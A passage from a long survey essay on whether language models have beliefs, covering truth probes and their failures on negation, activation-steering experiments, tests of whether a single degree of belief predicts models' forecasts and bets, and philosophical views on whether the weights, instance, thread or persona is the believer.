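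The probe was not simply ranking answers by how likely the model was to give them, since an answer the model never gave would then have ranked near the bottom. But a right answer can rank first by chance if the list of candidates is short. With four wrong candidates and one right one, this would happen one time in five.

Gekhman and colleagues say a model knows an answer perfectly when K equals 1. K depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the top answer can still have a low score. The probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of 0.465, meaning it was slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

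The researchers also had to show the model each candidate answer before the probe could score it. They therefore measured the model's activations as it read "Volvo Buses" after the question, which is closer to recognizing an answer than to recalling one. The same difference mattered for the reversal curse, where models that could not produce a name could often pick it from a list. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy rose to 32.0 percent when the researchers added the correct answer to lists that lacked it.

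### The trouble with "not"

All of this assumes that the probes detect truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this by adding "not" to some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on affirmative statements correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of the affirmative scientific statements but only 37 to 41 percent of the negated ones. On negated statements about companies they scored 43 to 56 percent, and five of the six results for negated statements were worse than chance.

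A probe that ignored "not" would have been right about only 18 percent of the negated facts, because it would have been wrong wherever it had been right before the negation. These probes must have responded to the word somewhat, but not enough to reverse most of their classifications. Adding negated statements about one subject to the training set raised accuracy on the other subject to only 53 to 63 percent.

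The method without labels also failed on these statements, with accuracies of 50 to 57 percent. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the loss because exactly one sentence in each pair contains "not". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes such failures to the method's assumption, which may be false, that truth is the most prominent difference left after subtracting the averages for "yes" and "no".

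Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more training data cannot fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and among those, the true statements are also the ones that are commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe that detects either of those properties would therefore score as high as one that detects truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had more success with negation in the LLaMA 2 models. They suggest that a probe trained only on affirmative statements may detect how closely the words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, but "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, so a probe trained on both kinds of statement can't rely on association. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities did better on negated statements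 about Spanish words. In the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 percent of affirmative statements about Spanish words.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the earlier failures by finding two directions. Along one, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they are negated. Along the other, the sides swap when a statement is negated. In this invented example, the second direction has twice the effect of the first:

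| Statement | General truth direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, negated | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't teach it to separate the two directions, because both indicate truth in those statements. If the probe adds them together, it gets every negated statement wrong, while a probe that uses only the general direction gets all four right. Bürger and colleagues found the same arrangement in several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. *Truth is Universal* reports that the classifier they built from it was 94 percent accurate on simple statements.

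More recent work has found limits to how general this direction is. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and the task, and appear in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning. Simply telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions and how well probes worked on new material. Researchers are still looking for methods that need no labels, as in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026).

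### Four standards for an internal belief

Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism of probes raises the question of what a successful one would have to find. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
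- **Coherence.** It treats a claim and its negation as opposites, gives rewordings of a claim the same value, and extends to combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what to output.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes for accuracy and Burns and colleagues trained theirs for coherence, but either kind could succeed by detecting something other than truth. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, since a representation is of little use to researchers if they must look for it in a new place for every sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a truth direction that moved from layer to layer if a theory predicted where to find it, so the results of Poulis and colleagues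 do not rule out uniformity.

Gemma's answer about the Volvo B58 shows that a mismatch between internal states and answers can leave it unclear which is the belief. The probe ranked the candidates perfectly, which counts toward accuracy, although its score for the right answer was too low to count as acceptance. Its coherence is doubtful because it scored "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, even though the researchers counted both as names for the right company. They also asked each question in only one wording, so they did not test whether the ranking would hold if the question were reworded. As for uniformity, the probe did better than the outputs on all four kinds of question, but it had been trained on the same four kinds. Its scores cannot show use, because they measure what someone can extract from the activations, not what the model does with them.

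### Changing the activations

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between containing information and using it with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts and buys stocks based on his own bad predictions. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into accurate verdicts that do not affect the model's answers.

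Even if the probe's results match the model's answers, the model may not use the information the probe detects, since the results and the answers could both depend on something else in the activations. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite such an experiment on grammar, in which erasing the information about whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the matching verb.

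Marks and Tegmark did this for truth. They gave LLaMA 2 a few statements about Spanish words, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a new statement for the model to label. While the model processed a false statement, they added to its activations the difference between the average true statement and the average false one. They then measured how far the model's output moved:

effect = (output after the change − output before) / (output for true statements − output before)

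"Output" here means the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. If the output is normally −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, the gap is 1.2. If the change raises the output for false statements to +0.42, it closes 1.02 of that gap, so the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

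In the model with 13 billion weights, one direction was taken from statements about cities and their negations. Adding it to false statements about Spanish words had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true ones had an effect of 0.97. So the model used something along this direction, even on a subject that wasn't used to find it. A direction found by logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. Yet the two probes classified these statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses.

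One result complicates the conclusion that the model was using truth. Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from text with likely and unlikely endings, unrelated to facts. As a probe, it separated true from false statements poorly, but adding it to false statements still had an effect of 0.70. This may be because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always likely text. An intervention can show that a model uses the information along a direction, but researchers still need tests on negations and other subjects to identify that information.

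Labeling a sentence "TRUE" is also only a small part of what a belief does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone who wants to save money and asks a model whether to buy a $50 record player or a $75 one. In their example, researchers push the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsity. If the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper option, the representation affects its advice as well as its labels, which is much better evidence that it works as a belief than a changed label alone.

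### Misreport, unused information or two states?

One interpretation is that the probe finds the model's belief and the output doesn't match it. The UnifiedQA result fits this well. Examples of wrong answers led the model to give more wrong answers, while the information the probe read stayed as accurate as before. Similarly, a person who plays along with a game of wrong answers keeps the same beliefs. But the result would look the same if the model had never used the information the probe read to answer questions.

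Misreporting is a less plausible explanation for the answer to the Volvo question. The model had just read the words "Volvo Buses" when the probe scored it. When the same model answers "BMW" without having seen those words, the experiment gives no evidence that its internal state favors Volvo Buses, so it may have no such belief to misreport. The model may be able to recognize the right answer but fail to recall it.

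The probe may instead have found information that the model does not use, like the uncle's nephew or niece. This explanation fits many of the disagreements Liu and colleagues studied, since the probe's advantage came largely from training on labeled data, which matched its confidence more closely to its accuracy. The explanation does not fully fit the Volvo question, because some of the information reached the output. Gemma almost never produced "Volvo Buses", but when asked to check that answer, it gave "True" a probability of 0.980. In every setting Gekhman and colleagues tested, asking the model to check answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than using its probability of producing them.

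This gap between producing and checking answers suggests that a model may have two belief-like states, one guiding what it says and another guiding what it accepts. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this. Combining the probe with the model's direct answers beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the answers must have drawn on information that the probe missed. But the model could draw on two sources of information without having two beliefs. When checking answers, Gemma gave "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same score of 0.980, which is better evidence that it accepts either company than that it has a settled belief in one.

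An intervention could help decide between these interpretations. Researchers could strengthen the pattern that the probe associates with a right answer and see what changes:

- If Gemma starts to answer "Volvo Buses" unprompted, the pattern can guide its answers, and the original failure needs another explanation, such as poor recall.
- If only its verdicts on suggested answers change, production and checking depend on different states.
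- If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the model does not use, at least for these tasks.

For a dispositionalist, the result would explain Gemma's dispositions, but there would be no further fact about what it really believes. Gemma usually answers "BMW", accepts "Volvo Buses" when someone suggests it, and accepts "BMW Group" as readily. On this view, Gemma shows too little of the pattern of dispositions to count as believing that Volvo Buses makes the B58, whatever a probe finds.

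### Belief, acceptance and fragments

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that a state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An engineer planning repairs to the Ardle Bridge may believe that a cable is probably sound but accept that it is corroded, because wrongly assuming it is sound would be dangerous. Within the plan, her acceptance guides what she does and has to fit with her other assumptions, much as a belief would.

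Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across practical situations, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. An engineer may treat a bridge cable as unsafe at work, where a mistake would be serious, and still say over dinner that it is probably fine. Training a probe on true and false statements doesn't teach it to tell belief from acceptance, because the labels record only whether each statement is true.

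Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about fragmented belief. If a model had separate bodies of information that were active in different contexts, a probe trained in one context would detect only the information active there. It might indicate a stable belief that disappears in other contexts, or find no general truth direction even though the model has many beliefs tied to particular contexts.

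One worry is that researchers find the concepts they look for. In work on a model trained to play the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled pieces by color or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe for "true" might be a poor substitute for a probe for "widely believed by experts".

The objection is convincing against a probe that reads one set of statements in one setting, but researchers can also vary the setting. They could tell a model in one case that a mistake about the cable would kill people, and in another that it would waste a few minutes, while keeping the evidence the same. A reading that changed with the stakes would suggest acceptance, while one that changed only with the evidence would suggest belief. To look for fragments, they could ask about the same claim in several contexts and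 see whether the reading and the answers change together. Friedman and Duede allow that someone might design such a study, but they think working out the right data would be a research project in itself.

Poulis and colleagues' finding about instructions makes these studies harder to interpret. If a probe's reading drops when the prompt mentions danger, the model may have stopped treating the claim as true, or the new wording may have moved the truth direction so that the old probe no longer fits. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the model's answers and recommendations had changed as well. This supports Friedman and Duede's main claim, that researchers need evidence from a model's behavior as well as from inside it to show which state, if any, is a belief.

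## Can one degree of belief predict a model's answers and choices?

A doctor who thinks that a patient probably has kidney disease will say so when asked, recommend a test, and accept a bet on the diagnosis at good odds. A single degree of belief explains all three. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They inferred one number from some of a model's answers and checked whether it predicted the others, rather than searching the activations for a belief. This is close to the test an interpretationist would set.

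### Sixteen questions about each case

The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas. The medical cases were profiles of patients from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players talk and vote to find out who is secretly a werewolf. The model read a transcript and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. The remaining cases each described two versions of a social science experiment, and the unknown was whether version A had produced a higher average response than version B.

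Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice among five ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions under stated conditions, in three framings (ways of describing the same decision) with four settings each. In one setting, the kidney prompts amounted to this:

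| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy one. |
| Bet | Accepting gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. |

The three instructions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. Let z be the degree of belief that the event will occur, and let a bet gain r points if it does and lose 1 if it doesn't. Then

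expected gain = z × r − (1 − z) × 1

The expected gain is positive when z is greater than 1 / (r + 1). A believer with z at 25 percent should decline the bet at r = 2, where the expected gain is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, and accept it at r = 4, where it is 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25. The same believer should leave the patient unscreened when the threshold is 33.3 percent or a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test, and should screen when the threshold is 20 percent or a missed case is four times as bad. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

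### From a degree of belief to a choice

Nobody can observe z directly, and a language model's answers are partly random. Smolin and Wilder therefore assumed that z sets the probability of each choice:

log-odds of choosing the action = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent and rises with p. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each question. Together they fix a cutoff, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β sets how sharply its choices change around that cutoff. If the cutoffs match the instructions, a believer at 25 percent would accept the two bets this often:

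| Slope β | Accepts at r = 2 | Accepts at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 64% |
| 6 | 8% | 85% |

Smolin and Wilder required the slope β to be positive. Screening a patient makes more sense as disease becomes more likely, so a higher z should make screening more likely. If β were negative, the formula could describe a model that screens patients less often the more strongly it believes they are ill. In that case z might still predict the model's choices, but it would be hard to call z a degree of belief that the patient is ill.

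Without such limits the test would be too easy to pass, because one number can store any set of answers. Sixteen yes-or-no answers could be written as the digits of a decimal beginning 0.1101, and a complicated enough rule could recover them. The simple formula rules this out. The hypothesis fails if a model's statements about likelihood are little help in predicting its choices, or if predicting those choices takes a second hidden number or a more complicated curve.

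For each model and subject, the researchers fitted the constants on about 64 percent of the cases and set aside 20 percent for testing. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

### How well the number predicts

The study covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Its main measure, concordance, uses pairs of cases that got different answers to the same question, such as a patient the model chose to screen and one it did not. Concordance is the share of these pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models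 scored much lower.

A model can have high concordance without following its instructions. Suppose its degrees of belief about five patients are 5, 15, 25, 35 and 60 percent. Told to screen anyone at 20 percent or above, it screens only the patient at 60. Concordance is a perfect 1 because the patient it screened has the highest percentage, but it wrongly left out the patients at 25 and 35. Its cutoff is between 35 and 60 percent instead of at 20.

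Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter test, in which the formula had to use the threshold stated or implied in the prompt. They fitted it on two framings and predicted choices in the third, then did the same with subjects. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, they became much less accurate, so an observer would need to study such a model in each setting before predicting its choices there.

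Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, and neither did replacing the straight line with a flexible curve. An observer may not need many questions to find z, because for the best models the stated probability alone recovered over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This percentage measures only improvement over guessing, which has a concordance of 0.50. If all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93 percent.

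### The same decision in three framings

Someone who gives an event a 25 percent chance and then refuses a bet on it at four to one seems to contradict herself. Weaker models often did something similar. Their cutoffs, the degrees of belief they needed before acting, changed with the framing and were often higher for a bet than for the equivalent action in another framing. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model, whose cutoffs were close to the instructed ones.

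A shifted cutoff doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs. If a model reliably accepts the four-to-one bet when z is above 40 percent and declines it otherwise, z still explains its bets. The model might be cautious about gambling, as many people are, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether that would be irrational. They suggest that some weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities, so converting these beliefs into a number or a choice distorts them differently each time.

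This defense works only to the extent that z predicts a model's choices. If the choices hardly depend on z, a misplaced cutoff is not the model's only problem. In the weakest models in the study, the relationship between z and choices was weak and noisy.

### Reasoning changes the number

Because the models had to reason before answering, a model could reach different views in two runs on the same case. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every subject, without asking for a number. They then had the model continue from each piece five times and give a probability, which made 750 answers per model and subject.

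About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case was associated with differences in the reasoning already written. For example, suppose answers average 20 percent after one piece of reasoning and 40 percent after another, so each average is 10 points from the overall mean of 30. If individual answers also typically fall 10 points from the average for their own piece of reasoning, differences between the averages account for half the variation. This share doesn't show how large the total variation was.

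The researchers repeated the prediction test with 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still predicted answers given after another, but answers given after the same piece usually predicted each other better. So z partly measures something specific to the instance and partly something common to all instances of the model. Differences in reasoning might also explain part of the conflict between forecasts made in separate conversations, such as Gemini's 35 and 88 percent about Taiwan.

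### Models that bet against their own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, got a much less favorable result. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured a model's confidence in a forecast, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. In every condition, each model bet on the side its confidence favored at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

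Confusion about the betting rules can't explain this for the stronger models. In a warm-up, the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25 or 75 percent chance of heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bet every time.

The market's probability is evidence, so a sensible forecaster might revise her view after seeing it. That can explain why she would bet less, but not why she would bet on the other side. Suppose she starts at 70 percent and finds the market at 40. If she moves part of the way toward the market, to 50 percent for example, she should still bet on "yes", though less heavily.

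The bets were fairly consistent with one another, although they did not match the confidence the researchers had measured. The models usually chose the same side whether the researchers told them to maximize their average winnings or to also avoid large losses (a logarithmic utility function).

Several differences between this study and Smolin and Wilder's might reconcile their results. Smolin and Wilder's later study used some newer models, supplied evidence about each case, and offered payoffs that carried no information about the event. It also had the model reason before every answer, whereas Pal and colleagues, in one of their methods, read confidence from the probabilities of "T" and "F" as the reply, which leaves no room for written reasoning. Most of Smolin and Wilder's analysis allowed the model's cutoff to differ from the one in the instructions, while Pal and colleagues counted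 a bet on the wrong side of the market as an error even if a shifted cutoff explained it.

Pal and colleagues also found gaps between models' confidence and their behavior in tests that didn't involve betting. They gave models trivia questions and a search tool, and told them to use it only when unsure. Most models searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and almost absent for some combinations of model and measure. In another test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to defend the answers they were more confident in, but this relationship was also only moderate.

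Well-calibrated models were not reliably better at acting in line with their confidence. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 80 percent of the claims it gives an 80 percent probability turn out to be true. Across the tests, the correlation between calibration and acting consistently with confidence averaged only 0.17. Pal and colleagues think that faulty measures of confidence and fragile behavior both contribute to the gap between confidence and action. They also doubt that a model must have a fixed internal confidence.

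### Does the stated probability leave something out?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which Wilder also worked on, found more mixed results for medical choices. The researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

If a stated probability reflects everything the model takes into account about a patient's condition, the model's diagnosis should add no information about whether the patient is ill. A model might give each of 100 patients a 30 percent probability of heart disease, then diagnose 50 of them, of whom 20 are ill, and clear the other 50, of whom 10 are ill. The diagnosed patients are ill twice as often as the cleared ones, so the model must have used something that the 30 percent left out.

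All 16 combinations of model setting and medical task failed this test, but by different amounts. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

The researchers also checked whether choices shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Choices clearly shifted that way in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others the shift might have been zero, and Llama 4 Scout's choices on childhood fever shifted in the wrong direction. Both tests work without knowing the model's preferences, but they assume that those preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, any behavior would pass, because an interpreter could invent a separate preference for every patient.

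A believer should pass these tests, but passing them doesn't prove belief. An agent that chose at random and stated random probabilities would pass the test of whether choices add information, and a skilled deceiver could pass both tests.

### Confidence without the right cutoff

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's confidence affects what it does. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. A model's confidence the first time strongly predicted whether it would abstain the second time, even after the researchers accounted for the question's difficulty.

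To test whether confidence affects how often Gemma abstains, the researchers calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then added a scaled version of this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while Gemma worked on new questions. Raising the confidence signal made Gemma abstain less, and lowering it made Gemma abstain more. This is much better evidence for a state that guides behavior than a correlation between two answers would be.

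But a model can use its confidence and still choose badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty. They lost far more than they would have if they had abstained whenever their stated confidence was low. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, such a model may have a positive slope but a cutoff that barely changes with the stakes.

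How a prompt states the policy may matter here. Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and the models adjusted their behavior as that level changed. If the prompt gives a penalty instead, the model must work out the level itself. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study likewise treated a stated threshold differently from an equivalent bet.

It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four models that do not reason before answering and found that stated confidence was more closely tied to whether the model would commit to an answer than to whether the answer was right. That would make stated confidence a good guide to the model's actions, as Smolin and Wilder found, but it could reflect acceptance in Bratman's sense as well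 as belief.

### Can anyone measure a model's confidence?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual ways of measuring them may fail. They discuss three methods, using as an example the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, but they can't treat a single answer as its degree of belief, because sampling is random. A model that answers "75 percent" might have answered "90 percent" on another run.

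Repeating the question 100 times and counting the answers avoids that problem, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. A model that answers "Yes" 80 percent of the time at temperature 1 will do so about 94 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and 67 percent at temperature 2, even though its weights are the same. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1, the usual setting in training, might be the natural choice, along with sampling from all possible tokens. They still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief.

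The remaining method takes the probability of "Yes" from the model's output. This is the probability of a token rather than a degree of belief in a claim, and the model could also agree by writing "sure" or "absolutely". Hofweber and colleagues handle this by adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and dividing by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "probably" 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, so a formula based on one wording arbitrarily favors that wording.

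These objections are weaker against Smolin and Wilder's method, which treats each answer as a noisy indicator of z and uses temperature 1 throughout. But the stated probabilities still set the scale for z. If a model's stated probabilities were all too high, z would be too high as well, even if z predicted every choice.

Keeling and Street also say that "degree of belief" can mean either a real mental state that helps cause behavior or a number that an observer constructs from an agent's choices. They think that scientists who ascribe confidence to models usually mean the mental state. Smolin and Wilder's results are more directly relevant to the constructed number.

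### Long tasks, recalled facts and the limits of prediction

Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions and left longer tasks to later work. Some evidence suggests that models do worse on longer tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B at first revised its beliefs about an opponent by about the right amount, but revised them too little in later rounds. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several leading models became more overconfident during multi-step tasks. Neither result shows that a single degree of belief would stop predicting a model's choices, because a model that revises its beliefs too little or is overconfident can still act on them.

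The study also provides little evidence about factual recall. Every prompt included the patient's profile, the game transcript or the description of the experiment, so the model always had the same evidence. A model could do very well on these tasks and still fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Wilder points out in the blog post *do llms have beliefs* that a system can be completely predictable without believing anything. He thinks belief also requires that the predictions work by treating the system as at least roughly rational. This is why the study required a positive slope and compared the cutoffs with the instructed ones.

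A risk calculator is a hard case for this standard. Suppose it computes a patient's chance of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, then applies whatever threshold, costs or odds the user enters. That one number would predict all its outputs, including where each cutoff falls, yet few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could reply that the calculator handles only one kind of question, while the same language model also makes judgments about werewolves and experiments. A representationalist would ask whether anything inside the model plays the part of z. These tests cannot settle that because they use only the model's outputs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

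## Whose belief is it when answers change with the conversation?

In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan at 35 percent and the chance of neither at 88 percent. These forecasts amount to incoherence, rather than disagreement between two forecasters, only if a single believer gave both. That believer might be the weights, the instance, or the character that the model presents to the user.

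### The weights, the instance and the thread

Both conversations used the same weights, so if the weights are the believer, Gemini contradicted itself about Taiwan. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues against treating the weights as the believer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes his reasons: a model is an abstract mathematical function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs describes it. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between servers in New York and Texas, and one chip may process many conversations at once.

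Chalmers proposes that a user is talking to a "thread", a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that he compares a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which is still one cart even though it runs on machines around the world. He also draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home. On this view, the two forecasts about Taiwan came from two entities that disagree. Chalmers calls their states "quasi-beliefs", meaning that the entities behave as if they have beliefs, whether or not they do.

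Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They look for something whose behavior can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. They argue that an instance passes this test but the model as a whole does not. An interpreter can predict much of what an instance does by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in the prompt. On this view, two instances that give opposite answers are separate believers with different opinions.

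The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any believer lasts through a conversation. The model computes each token separately, and he argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that activations reused from earlier tokens also connect the computations. When Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 such connections (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens). These connections can carry something like a plan. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", its activations represented "rabbit" before it started the line.

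This also gives them a reason to prefer the instance to the thread. Companies sometimes switch a conversation from one model to another. The new model can read the transcript but can't use the old model's activations, so it might finish the line with a different rhyme. Chalmers's thread survives the switch, while Beckmann and Butlin would say a second mind has taken over.

### Characters and role play

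Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot plays characters from a huge repertoire. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) traces this variety to pretraining on text from many speakers, which teaches a model to express the conflicting beliefs of different groups. If models role-play, a model that gives opposite answers in two conversations no more contradicts itself than an actor does when his characters in two plays disagree.

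A character may also seem to have something in mind when it doesn't. In the game of twenty questions, one player secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that a model can play without picking an object, by giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If someone reruns the last step, the model may name a different object.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses this game to study consistency, and describes the model's state after each answer as probabilities over the possible objects. If eight objects still fit the answers, a player who has picked one gives it a probability of 1, while a player who hasn't might give each 1/8. Both can answer every question without contradiction, so a consistent transcript doesn't show that the player had secretly picked an object.

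Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are more stable than this picture implies. They define a persona as a stable, recurring pattern of dispositions that people can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. Their evidence includes an experiment by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 characters and compared the models' activations. Four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation in Gemma 2, but it took 19 to account for the same share in Llama 3.3. The main direction ran from roles similar to the trained assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

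A long conversation about a model's own experience can push it away from the assistant end until it says that it is conscious. In one such conversation with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activations from the model's earlier turns but left the text unchanged. They then asked the model ten times who it was. With the original activations, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the edited ones, it called itself a "language model" every time. This small experiment on one model suggests that stored activations, as well as the text, help a persona persist.

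They conclude that personas offer two more candidates for the believer. On the instance-persona view, the believer is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the set of mechanisms that produces a persona in every conversation where that persona appears. They do not choose among these two views and the view that the believer is the whole instance.

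| Who believes | Opposite answers in two conversations | A changed answer within one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer contradicts itself | The same believer gives both answers |
| The instance (Goldstein and Lederman) | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind or contradicts itself |
| The thread (Chalmers) | Two quasi-believers disagree | The same, even if the company switches models |
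| The instance-persona | Two believers disagree | One believer, unless the persona changed |
| The model-persona | One believer contradicts itself, if the persona is the same | One believer, unless the persona changed |
| Only characters (role play) | Two characters disagree | A character changes, or the model starts playing another |

On the model-persona view, one mind can again hold contradictory beliefs in different conversations. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who credibly tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event, so that it believes both p and not-p. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison suits their example, but it fits the forecasts about Taiwan less well, because those conversations differed in the question asked, not in any news about China.

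On many questions, it makes little difference which candidate we treat as the believer, because the instances agree. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that ambiguity or indifference couldn't explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on a narrow task often did, taking incompatible positions on AI safety and their own inner states.

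### Giving up well-established claims

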